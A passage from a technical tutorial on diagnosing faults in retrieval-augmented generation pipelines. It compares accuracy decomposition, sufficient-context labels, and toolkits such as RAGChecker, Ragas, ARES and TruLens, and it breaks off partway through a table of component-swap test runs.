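On TriviaQA, the model correctly answered nearly two-thirds of the questions for which the right page was not ranked first. Memory is unlikely to explain all of these correct answers, since BART, a language model without retrieval, answered only 32% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. The right page may have been second or third in the list, where the generator could still read it, or a page not labelled as right may have contained the answer.

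The rule lowers scores especially sharply on questions that need two pages. On HotpotQA, the RAG model's score fell from 27.0% to 3.2%. For diagnosis, the evidence should therefore count as found if it reached the prompt, whatever its rank.

Missing labels distort joint scores too. After the FEVER competition, volunteers checked sentences that the systems had returned for 618 claims and found 308 new sets of evidence. They focused on claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate of missing evidence across all claims is probably lower.

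### Splitting accuracy into two parts

The last two rows of the KILT table suggest a general method. A context is **sufficient** if it has enough information to give a definite answer to the question. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, a₁ the accuracy on those questions and a₀ the accuracy on the rest. Every question belongs to one group or the other, so

accuracy = s·a₁ + (1 − s)·a₀

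Suppose the context was sufficient for 140 of the same 200 questions, and the pipeline answered 119 of those correctly. Of the other 60, it answered 15 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstained on 25. Then s is 140/200 = 0.70, a₁ is 119/140 = 0.85 and a₀ is 15/60 = 0.25. Accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.67, as before.

We can now estimate how much each repair would be worth:

| Repair | Formula | Gain in accuracy |
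|---|---|---|
| Perfect retrieval: every context becomes sufficient | (1 − s)(a₁ − a₀) | 18 points |
| Perfect reading: every sufficient context gives a correct answer | s(1 − a₁) | 10.5 points |
| Both | 1 − accuracy | 33 points |

The first two gains add up to 28.5 points, which leaves 4.5 points, or nine questions, that require improving both the search and the generator. With perfect retrieval, the generator would receive sufficient context for all 60 poorly supplied questions but would still get about 15% of them wrong. An engineer who classifies every failure as either "retrieval" or "generation" has to count these nine under one of them, which can make that component look worse.

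The 18-point estimate also assumes that the generator would do as well on the 60 repaired questions as it does on the other 140. This may be optimistic. Questions the retriever fails on may be vague or need several facts, which also makes them harder to answer. If the generator answered only 60% of the repaired questions correctly, perfect retrieval would produce 36 correct answers instead of 15, a gain of 21 questions, or 10.5 points. Perfect reading would produce the same gain. Below 60%, the generator would be the bottleneck. The operator can measure this rate by giving the generator known good passages for these questions and counting the correct answers.

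Perfect retrieval may also be impossible. If the collection doesn't contain answers to 20 of the 60 questions, a better retriever can help with only the other 40.

One change often affects both s and a₁. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that retrieving more passages kept raising the share of prompts that contained the evidence, while answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. If a longer prompt raises s from 0.70 to 0.80 but its extra distractors lower a₁ from 0.85 to 0.75, accuracy falls from 67% to 65% even though retrieval has improved.

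The estimate for perfect reading assumes that the generator keeps its 15 correct answers from insufficient contexts. If it always abstained on those contexts, it would lose these answers, and perfect reading of the other 140 contexts would raise accuracy by only three points, to 70%. But it would also avoid the 20 wrong answers, which might matter more to an employee planning parental leave.

### Deciding whether a context is sufficient

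The formula needs a sufficiency label for every question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A context that says only that he lives in Paris is not sufficient, since he could live in Paris, Texas. If it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A sufficient context may require the reader to combine several facts, but it must contain the links between them.

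Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency. If a handbook and a memo give different numbers of days and nothing shows which is current, both passages are relevant and recall may be perfect, but the contradiction makes the context insufficient.

The definition doesn't involve a reference answer, so an operator can apply it to live questions. A context with the wrong answer can therefore be sufficient, as with the misprinted Eiffel Tower leaflet. A generator that repeats the misprint lowers a₁. Joren and colleagues found real cases like this, where the source conflicted with the reference answer.

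A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied the labels automatically. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%.

The human labels on those 115 cases also give real values for the formula. The context was sufficient in 54.8% of cases. GPT-4o answered 82.5% of these and 23.1% of the rest correctly, for an overall accuracy of 56%. Under the same assumption as before, perfect retrieval would add 27 points and perfect reading would add 10, while the remaining 8 points would require both. Retrieval would be the bottleneck on these questions, but the researchers chose many of the contexts to be misleading, so the balance could be quite different for an ordinary pipeline.

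#### Correct answers without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues then used the automatic labels on about 1,450 questions from three datasets. They report that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, though their detailed results show 33% to 61% for the three large models and 7% to 38% for the smaller Gemma 27B. All these models date from 2024.

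A model can answer correctly from insufficient context for several reasons, the most obvious being parametric knowledge. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. In others, the context supplied one missing fact and parametric knowledge covered the rest. GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no context, and 60% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Unless the second group was easier, the incomplete passages helped. Correct answers also remained common after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer from memory.

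Labelling errors probably explain another part. In the 200-question example, suppose a judge mislabels 7% of each group. About ten questions with sufficient context move into the insufficient group, and most of them have correct answers. The measured a₀ rises from 25% to 34%, while a₁ falls only from 85% to 83%. a₀ changes more because the insufficient group is smaller, so mislabelled questions make up a larger share of it. A judge with 93% accuracy can therefore make a generator seem to rely on memory much more than it does. On the human-labelled cases, the five models answered only 8% to 23% of questions correctly without sufficient context, though those questions were also harder.

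The closest recent test supports the general finding. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) gave models partial records from an agent's memory and asked questions about them. In 203 cases, the visible part of the record wasn't enough to answer the question. The second model tested, from DeepSeek, still gave a definite answer in more than half of these cases, and some of its answers matched the reference. A program scored the answers, so a lenient LLM judge can't explain the matches. However, searching documents differs from using an agent's memory, and the results don't provide a new value for the 35% to 62% range.

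To separate memory from other causes, an operator can ask each test question once without any context. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) removes the questions that a model answers correctly without context, because a judge model may fill gaps in a context from its own memory and rate the context as sufficient. For diagnosis, it is better to keep these questions and mark them, since users will keep asking them.

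#### Cheaper substitutes

An easier test is to check whether the reference answer appears in the prompt. In Joren and colleagues' comparison, this agreed with the human labels in 81% of cases. The test can find a false match, such as the number 20 in a passage about parking, or miss a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "four weeks" in a policy where the reference has "20 working days".

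Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, shows that even this rough test reveals losses that candidate recall misses. The experiments used HotpotQA questions and allowed only 160 tokens of evidence in the prompt. When the retriever had found all the necessary documents, the answer was still missing from 27% of the prompts. The generator's answer exactly matched the reference 50% of the time when the prompt contained the answer and 11% of the time when it did not.

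These figures are values of s, a₁ and a₀ for cases where the search succeeded. They suggest that choosing text for the prompt more effectively could add up to about 10 points. The effect would probably be smaller in most pipelines, since 160 tokens is a fifth of one passage at OpenAI's default length. Some of the 27% also contained the answer in different words.

Hit rate is a poor substitute for s when questions need several facts. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), one system retrieved some of the evidence for 97% of the questions but answered only 61% correctly. Its recall was 39%, so most of the evidence was missing. Using the hit rate as s would have attributed nearly all the wrong answers to the generator.

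### The four categories of RAG-X

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) also combines results question by question, but it pairs retrieval with support instead of correctness. Its main example is a pipeline that answered 59 questions about US preventive medicine guidelines, using three passages for each.

Every question goes through two tests. The first checks whether any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, by looking for the same text, then for similar words, then for similar meaning. The second uses an LLM judge's adherence score, which measures how well the context supports the generator's answer, and counts 0.7 or more as high. The table shows the results, with question counts calculated from the percentages.

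| Reference answer in the passages? | Adherence | Category | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | Effective use | 29 (49.2%) |
| yes | low | Information blindness | 5 (8.5%) |
| no | high | Lucky guess | 20 (33.9%) |
| no | low | Correct rejection | 5 (8.5%) |

Sivakumar and colleagues define a lucky guess as a correct answer that the generator produces even though the retriever failed. They conclude that a third of the responses were lucky guesses, which the 71% accuracy figure did not show.

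But neither test checks whether the generator's answer is correct. Effective use and lucky guesses, the two apparent successes, make up 49 of the 59 questions, or 83%. An accuracy of 71% means that only 42 answers were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. The published figures don't show how many of the 20 lucky guesses were correct. The number could be as low as three, if every answer in the other three categories was correct, or as high as 20.

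The paper also reports a 14-point gap between accuracy (71%) and the share of questions for which the passages contained the answer (57.6%), and treats it as the difference between apparent and grounded success. Because the gap compares two averages, it gives only the minimum number of questions answered correctly when the passages lacked the answer. There were at least eight such questions, but there could have been as many as 25.

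High adherence in a context without the answer is itself puzzling, and there are several ways it could happen:

- The generator repeated a passage that was wrong or about something else, so its answer was faithful but incorrect.
- The passages did contain the answer, in words that the automatic test missed.
- The generator answered from memory, and a lenient judge credited the answer to the context.

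Only the last is a lucky guess in the ordinary sense. For the whole category, the paper recommends improving the retriever's coverage, which would not help where the passages already contained the answer. "Correct rejection" has a similar problem, because an invented answer has low adherence, just as an abstention might.

With only 59 questions, the 33.9% is also imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. The method would be much more useful with a third column for correctness. Even without it, the results show why a support score can't replace a retrieval score. Average adherence was 0.84, although more than 40% of the contexts failed the first test.

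### From patterns to a suspect

Once all the measurements are in one table, the operator can look up each question's pattern in the table below. Pool recall is measured on the retriever's candidates, and prompt recall on the passages that reached the generator. "High" recall means that all the necessary facts are present. nDCG is measured on the reranked list before the cut-off, and a dash means that the score doesn't affect the verdict.

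| Pool recall | Prompt recall | nDCG | Faithfulness | Answer | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | – | wrong or abstains | Retriever, query rewriting, or a gap in the collection |
| high | low | low | – | wrong or abstains | Reranker |
| high | low | high | – | wrong or abstains | Cut-off: the prompt has too little room |
| high | high | – | low | wrong | Generator: it ignored the evidence |
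| high | high | – | high | wrong | A distractor, an outdated passage, or the reference answer |
| high | high | – | undefined | abstains | Generator: it overlooked the evidence |
| low | low | low | low | correct | Retriever: parametric knowledge hid the fault |
| low | low | low | high | correct | Relevance labels or the support judge |
| high | high | – | low | correct | Generator: it answered from memory or added claims |

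The parental-leave chatbot that overlooked the policy belongs in the sixth row, and the GDPR answer belongs in the seventh.

nDCG helps only when evidence is lost between the candidates and the prompt. If it is high, the reranker put the necessary passages near the top and the prompt had no room for them all. If it is low, the reranker is the suspect.

When retrieval seems to have failed but the answer is correct and fully supported by the context, the measurements contradict each other, because context that supports a correct answer must have contained the evidence. Either a relevance label is missing or the judge accepted a claim that the context does not support. A person should read a few of these cases before anyone changes the pipeline. Any lucky guess in RAG-X that was correct would be one of these cases.

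A faithful but wrong answer is the hardest pattern to assign to a component. For example, the prompt for a question about parental leave might contain both the parental-leave policy and a passage about sick leave, and the generator might give the number of sick-leave days. Every claim has support in the context, so faithfulness is 1. The generator used the wrong passage, but the reranker would have prevented the mistake by leaving that passage out. If the generator repeated last year's parental-leave policy, the collection needs updating. The operator has to trace the wrong claim to its passage to tell these cases apart.

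Tools also define "faithfulness" differently. This table requires the share of claims that the context supports. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which counts claims that don't contradict the context. Scores were about 0.90 with retrieved passages but rose to 0.978 with no context, because there was nothing to contradict. Under that definition, an answer can score high on faithfulness even when retrieval fails completely, which would put the GDPR case in the wrong row.

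Some early evidence suggests that such patterns lead to useful repairs. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for diagnosing and repairing pipelines, identified seven questions whose results contained too much irrelevant text, and adding a reranker improved all seven answers. Eight other questions had several parts and too few passages. Increasing the number of passages from three to six improved five of those answers, left two unchanged and made one worse. Fifteen questions are too few to establish how reliable such diagnoses are.

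### High recall with low faithfulness

Sources disagree about how to fix a common pattern, high recall with low faithfulness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) advises better reranking. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, treats low faithfulness as a generation problem caused by weak instructions to stick to the context. Wu and colleagues also attribute a failure to use correct retrieved information to the generator.

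Much of the disagreement probably comes from the word "recall". If it means pool recall, the textbook may well be right. The retriever could have found the leave policy and the reranker dropped it, so the generator answered from its training data instead. The answer would then be unfaithful, and better reranking would supply the missing passage. Bala's experiments show that such losses can be common when the prompt is short. But if the policy reached the prompt and the generator still gave a number that isn't in it, reranking can't be the main fault.

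A second argument for blaming the reranker draws on *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which distinguishes two reranking errors. The reranker can fail to pass on a necessary passage, or it can pass on irrelevant passages and rank them above the relevant ones. The second error can occur even when prompt recall is perfect, and distractors make generators less accurate.

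However, a generator misled by a distractor usually repeats what the distractor contains, so its answer is wrong but faithful, like the answer that gave the days of sick leave. Low faithfulness means that the context doesn't support the answer's claims. Distractors might contribute to this by making the evidence harder to find, but the generator could still have abstained. When prompt recall is high, low faithfulness is therefore a reason to check the generator first.

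A pattern in the averages may not appear in individual questions. Suppose prompt recall is 1 on 80 of 100 questions and 0 on the other 20, while faithfulness is 0.9 on the 80 and 0.2 on the 20. Average recall is 0.80 and average faithfulness is 0.76. An engineer who looked only at the averages might blame the generator for ignoring good evidence, but two-thirds of the lost faithfulness comes from the 20 questions for which the generator had no evidence.

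Such a mismatch isn't always an effect of averaging. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), which breaks questions into parts and checks the evidence for each, reports that unfaithful answers often accompany good retrieval. The operator should first select the questions with high prompt recall and check their faithfulness. If faithfulness is still low, the first repair to try is changing the generator or its instructions, and if it is high, the next step is to check the path from the index to the prompt.

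## Claim-level diagnosis with RAGChecker and similar toolkits

Judging a long answer as a whole doesn't show which parts are wrong. An answer about parental leave might give the right number of days, omit that the leave is paid, and include a made-up rule about unused days. The retriever may have caused one of these errors and the generator the other, so the engineer needs a diagnosis for each claim. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source toolkit that diagnoses answers claim by claim.

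### How RAGChecker sorts the claims

RAGChecker takes the question, the retrieved passages, the pipeline's answer and a reference answer. According to the software's repository page, Amazon Science's *RAGChecker* (2024), the reference answer is the only annotation an operator has to supply. The toolkit itself determines which passages are relevant.

A language model first extracts the claims from the answer and the reference answer. A checker, also a language model, then decides whether a text entails each claim, meaning the claim follows from the text. It checks the reference claims against the answer and each retrieved passage, and the answer's claims against the reference answer and each retrieved passage. A passage counts as relevant if it entails at least one reference claim.

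Suppose an employee asks how parental leave works, and the retriever returns four passages:

1. A current handbook page, which gives new employees 20 days of paid leave.
2. An old guide to applications, which tells employees to apply online and attach a doctor's certificate. The company has since dropped the certificate.
3. An old memo, which tells parents to take the leave in one block. The company now lets them split it.
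4. A page about parking.

The reference answer contains five claims:

| Reference claim | In the passages? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| New employees get 20 days. | yes (1) | yes |
| The leave is paid. | yes (1) | no |
| Employees apply online. | yes (2) | yes |
| Employees qualify after three months. | no | yes |
| Parents can split the leave. | no | no |

The pipeline's answer contains six:

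| Answer claim | In the reference? | In the passages? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employees get 20 days. | yes | yes (1) | Correct and supported |
| Employees apply online. | yes | yes (2) | Correct and supported |
| Employees qualify after three months. | yes | no | Self-knowledge |
| Applicants need a doctor's certificate. | no | yes (2, relevant) | Relevant noise |
| Parents must take the leave in one block. | no | yes (3, irrelevant) | Irrelevant noise |
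| Unused days carry over to the next year. | no | no | Hallucination |

The memo counts as irrelevant even though it is about parental leave, because it contains none of the reference claims. The scores follow from these two tables:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | reference claims in the passages / all reference claims | 3/5 |
| Context precision | relevant passages / all passages | 2/4 |
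| Context utilization | reference claims in both the passages and the answer / reference claims in the passages | 2/3 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | incorrect answer claims found in a relevant passage / all answer claims | 1/6 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | incorrect answer claims found in an irrelevant passage / all answer claims | 1/6 |
| Hallucination | incorrect answer claims found in no passage / all answer claims | 1/6 |
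| Self-knowledge | correct answer claims found in no passage / all answer claims | 1/6 |

RAGChecker also reports faithfulness, which is 4/6 here, and three scores for the answer as a whole. Precision is the share of answer claims that the reference supports (3/6), recall is the share of reference claims that the answer covers (3/5), and F1 combines the two (0.55).

Hallucination and self-knowledge add up to the unsupported-claim rate, so faithfulness is 1 minus their sum. Precision, the two noise sensitivities and hallucination also add up to 1, as long as a claim found in both relevant and irrelevant passages is counted only once. In Ru and colleagues' averages for eight pipelines, these four scores add up to between 98.7% and 100.1%. If precision falls by ten points, the other three must together rise by about ten, and checking which of them rose helps diagnose the drop.

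Context utilization does not fit into these sums because it counts reference claims instead of answer claims. For this reason, the sample output in LlamaIndex's *RAGChecker*, a guide to using the toolkit with a popular library for building pipelines, looks contradictory. The percentages fit a reference with 11 claims, of which six appear in the passages and three appear in the answer, but only one appears in both. Two correct facts in the answer were therefore missing from the passages, yet self-knowledge is 0. A checking error could explain this. So could an answer claim that mixed correct details from the model's memory with a wrong one, since RAGChecker would count the whole claim as a hallucination.

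### From a score to a component

Low claim recall suggests a retrieval problem, but RAGChecker receives only one list of passages, so its score doesn't show whether the search or the reranker failed. As with ordinary recall, an operator has to measure claim recall on both the candidate passages from the search and the passages that reach the prompt.

Low context utilization is the clearest sign of a generator fault. In the example, the handbook page was in the prompt, but the generator left out that the leave is paid. Even that omission could be reasonable if the employee had asked a narrower question than the one the reference answer covers.

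Ru and colleagues classify both noise sensitivities as generator scores, which is more doubtful. The generator took the doctor's certificate from an official guide and could not detect that the guide was out of date, so the fix is to remove the guide from the index.

A larger problem is that "incorrect" here only means "not in the reference answer". The *Noise Sensitivity* page in the documentation for Ragas, another toolkit that has adopted the score, gives an example. The question is what the Life Insurance Corporation of India is known for. One claim in the answer is that the company contributes to the country's financial stability, and a retrieved passage supports this. The reference doesn't mention it, so the claim counts as an error and noise sensitivity is 1/3.

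This probably inflates the published results. Across the eight pipelines, relevant noise sensitivity was 26% to 37%, while irrelevant noise sensitivity was only 4% to 6%. Ru and colleagues conclude that generators trust a relevant passage as a whole, including its misleading parts. But a generator would also draw on relevant passages for true details that the reference omits. For most subjects, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers by expanding short human ones, using only the passages that annotators had marked, so a correct detail from any other passage could count as noise.

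The differences between subjects fit this explanation. On questions about novels, which have short factual answers, relevant noise sensitivity was 18% to 30%. On open-ended questions about AI research, where no reference could include everything worth saying, it was 42% to 55%. The research questions were also harder, so some of the difference may come from real errors. An operator can check by reading a sample of the "noise" claims and counting how many are true.

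RAGChecker also doesn't distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims the reference leaves out, which Ru and colleagues list as a limitation of the toolkit. Separating the two would solve much of the problem.

The checker makes mistakes. Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B both to extract and to check claims, and tested it on an existing benchmark of labelled claims. It was right about 92% of the time in the setting without context, 78% with accurate contexts and 72% with noisy ones, which are the closest to ordinary search results. Average hallucination rates were only 3% to 10% and self-knowledge rates 1% to 3%, so checking errors could easily account for a difference of a point or two between pipelines. According to the repository page, the software combines its checks by default, and running them one by one is slower but slightly more accurate.

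### The test against human preferences

To test the toolkit, Ru and colleagues built eight pipelines from two retrievers and four generators, and ran them on 4,162 questions about ten subjects. The generators were GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all released in 2024 or earlier. They then selected 280 pairs of answers to the same question, one for each pair of pipelines in each subject.

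Two annotators compared each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The table shows how strongly some of the automatic scores correlated with the annotators' overall preferences.

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 0.70 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.48 |
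| ROUGE-L (word overlap with the reference) | 0.43 |
| TruLens groundedness | 0.19 |
| ARES faithfulness | 0.09 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 |

RAGChecker's agreement with human judges was fairly close to the judges' agreement with each other. It generally did better than the other metrics, but Ragas answer similarity was slightly better on completeness when the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores.

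The scores in the last three rows ignore the reference answer, and a faithful answer can be wrong, so they were unlikely to match preferences about correctness and completeness. These rows therefore don't show that the toolkits measure support badly.

The annotation method may have favoured RAGChecker. Annotators were instructed to consult a critique of each answer, which GPT-4 had written by comparing the answer with the reference. People who judge answers against a reference will agree more with a score that is also based on the reference.

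The test also covered only RAGChecker's scores for whole answers. Nobody asked the annotators whether the retriever had missed a fact or whether a passage had misled the generator. The correlation of 0.62 therefore supports using RAGChecker to compare pipelines, but it doesn't validate claim recall, noise sensitivity or the other diagnostic scores.

### What tuning did to the scores

Ru and colleagues also changed one setting at a time in three of the pipelines, using questions about writing, finance and AI research. The table gives the averages as percentages, with dashes for values they don't report in their summary.

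| Change | Claim recall | Faithfulness | Noise sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 20 passages | 61.5 → 77.6 | 88.1 → 92.2 | 34.0 → 35.4 | 51.7 → 53.4 |
| From 150 to 300 tokens per passage | 70.3 → 77.6 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 34.5 → 35.4 | 52.6 → 53.4 |
| More detailed instructions | – | 92.2 → 93.6 | 35.4 → 38.1 | – |

Quadrupling the number of passages raised claim recall by 16 points but F1 by less than two. At 20 passages, the generators used about 59% of the retrieved reference claims. If they had used the same share of the additional claims, the recall of their answers would have risen by nine or ten points. But context utilization generally fell as the context grew, and the longer prompts added some noise. The generators may also have been able to supply some of the additional facts without retrieval, in which case retrieving them changed little.

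The result shows that an engineer can't tell from a low retrieval score how much a particular fix will help. An engineer who saw a claim recall of 61.5% might reasonably have blamed the retriever, and could have been right, since a better retriever would find more facts without filling the prompt with extra text.

For the same amount of text, fewer, longer passages worked better than many short ones. Context precision rose with passage length but fell with the number of passages, and Ru and colleagues recommend fewer, longer passages when prompt length is limited, especially for easier questions. Increasing the overlap between neighbouring passages had little effect. It raised context precision from 69.3% to 71.1% but claim recall only from 77.8% to 78.1%, because the extra relevant passages mostly repeated the same facts.

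The more detailed instructions were to stay faithful to the passages, use as much of their relevant information as possible and watch for errors in them. Context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity also rose, despite the warning about errors. F1 improved steadily for GPT-4 and barely changed for Llama 3, which had been more faithful from the start. These effects might be quite different with current generators, and an operator can check by repeating the comparison.

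The experiments also show that faithfulness doesn't depend on the generator alone, since it rose by four points when the researchers changed only the number of passages. The toolkit maker DeepEval nevertheless attributes low faithfulness to the generator, low contextual relevancy to the passage length, the number of passages or the embedder, and low answer relevancy to the prompt template. These are reasonable places to look first, but a low score can also come from a component that DeepEval doesn't list for that metric.

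### Ragas, ARES and the TruLens triad

RAGChecker needs a reference answer for every question, which rules it out for most live traffic. Three other toolkits offer scores that don't.

TruLens has the simplest set, with three checks: context relevance (whether each passage is relevant to the question), groundedness (another name for faithfulness) and answer relevance (whether the answer addresses the question). TruLens' *The RAG Triad* describes an application that passes all three as "verified to be hallucination free up to the limit of its knowledge base".

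Checks for context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance cannot detect missing evidence. Suppose an employee handbook gives employees 30 days of parental leave, but an exception in another section gives new employees 20. If the retriever finds only the general rule, the chatbot will tell a new employee that they get 30 days. The passage is relevant, the answer is grounded in it and addresses the question, and the collection is accurate, but the answer is wrong. Claim recall would be 0, because the retrieved context doesn't contain the reference answer of 20 days.

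Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, originally proposed much the same three scores. Faithfulness is the usual share of supported claims, and the other two work as follows:

- **Answer relevance** comes from asking a model to write questions that the answer would fit, then measuring how similar their vectors are to the vector of the real question.
- **Context relevance** is the share of sentences in the context that a model picks out as needed for the answer.

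With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the scores agreed with people on 95% of WikiEval's paired comparisons for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, where guessing would give 50%. Simple word overlap matched the faithfulness result. Context relevance was the weakest because the model often failed to pick out the important sentences, especially in longer contexts.

Ragas has since grown well beyond this, and Ragas' *List of available metrics* now includes several scores that need a reference. The most important is context recall, which splits the reference answer into claims and counts those that the context supports. This is the same idea as RAGChecker's claim recall. Other names are misleading:

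- **Context precision** depends on order in Ragas but not in RAGChecker. With two relevant passages out of four, RAGChecker gives 0.5 in any order. The formula in Ragas' *Context Precision* gives 1 if they come first and 0.42 if they come last.
- **Context utilization** in Ragas measures whether the passages were useful for the answer that the pipeline gave. If the generator repeats a distractor, the distractor counts as useful. RAGChecker's score of the same name measures how many of the available reference claims the generator used.

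An operator should also check what the judge model accepts. In Ragas' *Context Recall* example, the reference answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The passage doesn't mention the tower, so context recall should be 0, but the printed result is 1.0.

*ragR* (2026), which brings four Ragas-style scores to the programming language R, found similar weaknesses when it compared the scores with two human annotators' judgments on three document collections. The scores generally agreed with the annotators, but less so for context precision and for spotting unsupported statements.

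*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) also measures context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, but trains its own judges. It uses a language model to write questions and answers from the operator's passages, then adds bad examples, such as passages from elsewhere in the same document and answers that contradict the source. Three small models, one for each score, are trained to tell the good examples from the bad. ARES needs no reference answers for the questions it scores, but people have to label about 150 examples or more. The toolkit uses these labels to correct the average scores and calculate confidence intervals.

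The corrected averages were accurate. On two datasets of real answers, the estimated share of faithful answers was within 2.5 points of the true share. The individual verdicts were much worse:

| Dataset | Faithful answers, true share | Faithful answers, estimated share | Individual verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations) | 45.8% | 47.8% | 62.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 85.9% | 83.5% | 84.0% |

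On the news dataset, labelling every answer faithful would have been correct 85.9% of the time, more often than ARES was. So although ARES can estimate how often a pipeline is unfaithful, it is poor at identifying which answers are unfaithful.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that ARES judged context relevance with 68% to 92% accuracy, compared with 15% to 36% for Ragas. The comparison is probably unfair to Ragas, whose score was the share of crucial sentences in a passage instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A long passage with one crucial sentence gets a low score even though it is relevant. Ragas still ranked the test systems fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72 to 0.94, compared with 0.83 to 1.0 for ARES.

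Judges trained on one kind of material don't always work on another. ARES judges still worked on new types of questions and documents in English, but tau fell to 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

The table compares the toolkits as diagnostic tools.

| Toolkit | Human input | Can it detect missing evidence? | Main weakness in attributing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | A reference answer for each question | Yes, with claim recall | Counts true claims as errors if the reference omits them |
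| Ragas | None for faithfulness or answer relevance; references for context recall and noise sensitivity | Only with references | Results depend heavily on the judge model |
| ARES | About 150 labelled examples or more | No | Individual verdicts are unreliable |
| TruLens triad | None | No | A partial search can pass every check |

Scores that don't require reference answers are still useful for monitoring a live system, where a sudden drop in faithfulness can alert the operator to a problem. A smaller set of questions with reference answers is much more informative for finding the cause.

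Someone still has to choose a repair, and in the tests of *RECTIFY*, the repairs needed varied with the search method. Keyword search mostly produced contexts with too much irrelevant text. Vector search, alone or combined with keyword search, left fewer failures. These were mainly multi-part questions with too few passages, or cases where the generator underused the evidence.

### The Orange study and question difficulty

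RAGChecker's human-preference test did not show whether claim recall measures retrieval. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, published in July 2026 by Quentin Brabant of the French telecoms company Orange, compares claim recall with ordinary recall in a company system.

The system answered questions in French about the company's documents. It combined keyword and vector search and gave the top five passages to GPT-3.5, a very old model by then. Employees wrote 96 test questions, 15 of which had no answer in the documents. For the others, they marked the text that contained the answer. Two evaluators rated the system's answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. Brabant compared the average ratings with scores from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and a fourth toolkit, Opik.

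| Retrieval score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Document-level recall | 0.05 |
| Word-level recall | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker's claim recall | almost 0.7 |

Document-level recall gives credit for any passage from the right document, even an irrelevant one such as the handbook's page on parking. The documents were up to 14,025 words long, so finding the right one was a poor test of whether the evidence had been retrieved. Word-level recall, the share of the marked words that appear in the retrieved passages, is a much better test.

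The length of the marked text also matters for choosing a score. Employees marked between 1 and 202 words. Some of Ragas's retrieval scores compare passages with the marked text character by character, without a language model. These scores correlated very weakly with word-level recall, probably because a one-word answer differs so much from the passage that contains it.

Claim recall predicted the ratings about twice as well as word-level recall did, and it may be the better measure of retrieval. The employees marked evidence on one page at a time, so the same fact could appear unlabeled on other pages. Claim recall counts a fact retrieved from one of those pages, but word-level recall does not.

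Brabant suspects another cause is that claim recall partly reflects how difficult a question is, or how easily the answer can be extracted from the passages. For example, a question about an opening date has a short reference answer that is easy to check against a passage and easy for a generator to get right. A question about why a company chose a supplier has a longer, vaguer reference answer that is harder to check and harder to get right.

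A study of one system cannot separate these explanations. A score that ignored the passages and gave 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one would still correlate well with answer quality on a single pipeline, because easy questions get better answers. But replacing the retriever with a broken one would not change any of the scores. With one answer per question, search quality changes only when the question does, so even a larger sample could not separate their effects.

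The results can still rule out a score that barely correlates with the human ratings, because it is not a good measure of what the evaluators rated. For example, the faithfulness scores that Brabant also tested correlated weakly, as expected, since they are computed without the reference answer.

Brabant recommends including at least two systems in such studies. Evaluators can then compare answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the result, and check whether the system that gave the better answer also has the higher score. Ru and colleagues' 280 pairs follow this design, but they used them to test scores for whole answers. Testing claim recall in the same way would require two retrievers with the same generator and the same questions.

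## Testing the diagnosis by swapping components

In Orange's system, low claim recall and poor answers may have occurred together only because some questions were harder than others. Every diagnosis based on scores alone has this weakness, including any made from the table of patterns and suspects.

An engineer can test the diagnosis by replacing one component and running the pipeline again with the same questions and everything else unchanged. If the answers improve by more than chance would explain, the replacement is the cause. Naveed and colleagues ran the same kind of test in reverse by deliberately introducing faults.

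### Four runs on the same questions

The basic test runs one generator four times and changes only the text in its prompt:

1. **No context.** The generator gets the question alone.
2. **Retrieved context.** The pipeline runs as usual.
3. **Ideal reordering.** The engineer uses the relevance labels to move the relevant candidates to the top of the retriever's list, then passes on the usual number of passages.
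4. **Oracle context.** The engineer supplies the labelled passages directly, whether or not the retriever found them.

Here are some invented results for the earlier pipeline that answered 67% of 200 questions correctly, assuming that the collection contains all the answers.

| Run | Correct | Increase | What the increase estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 15% | – | – |
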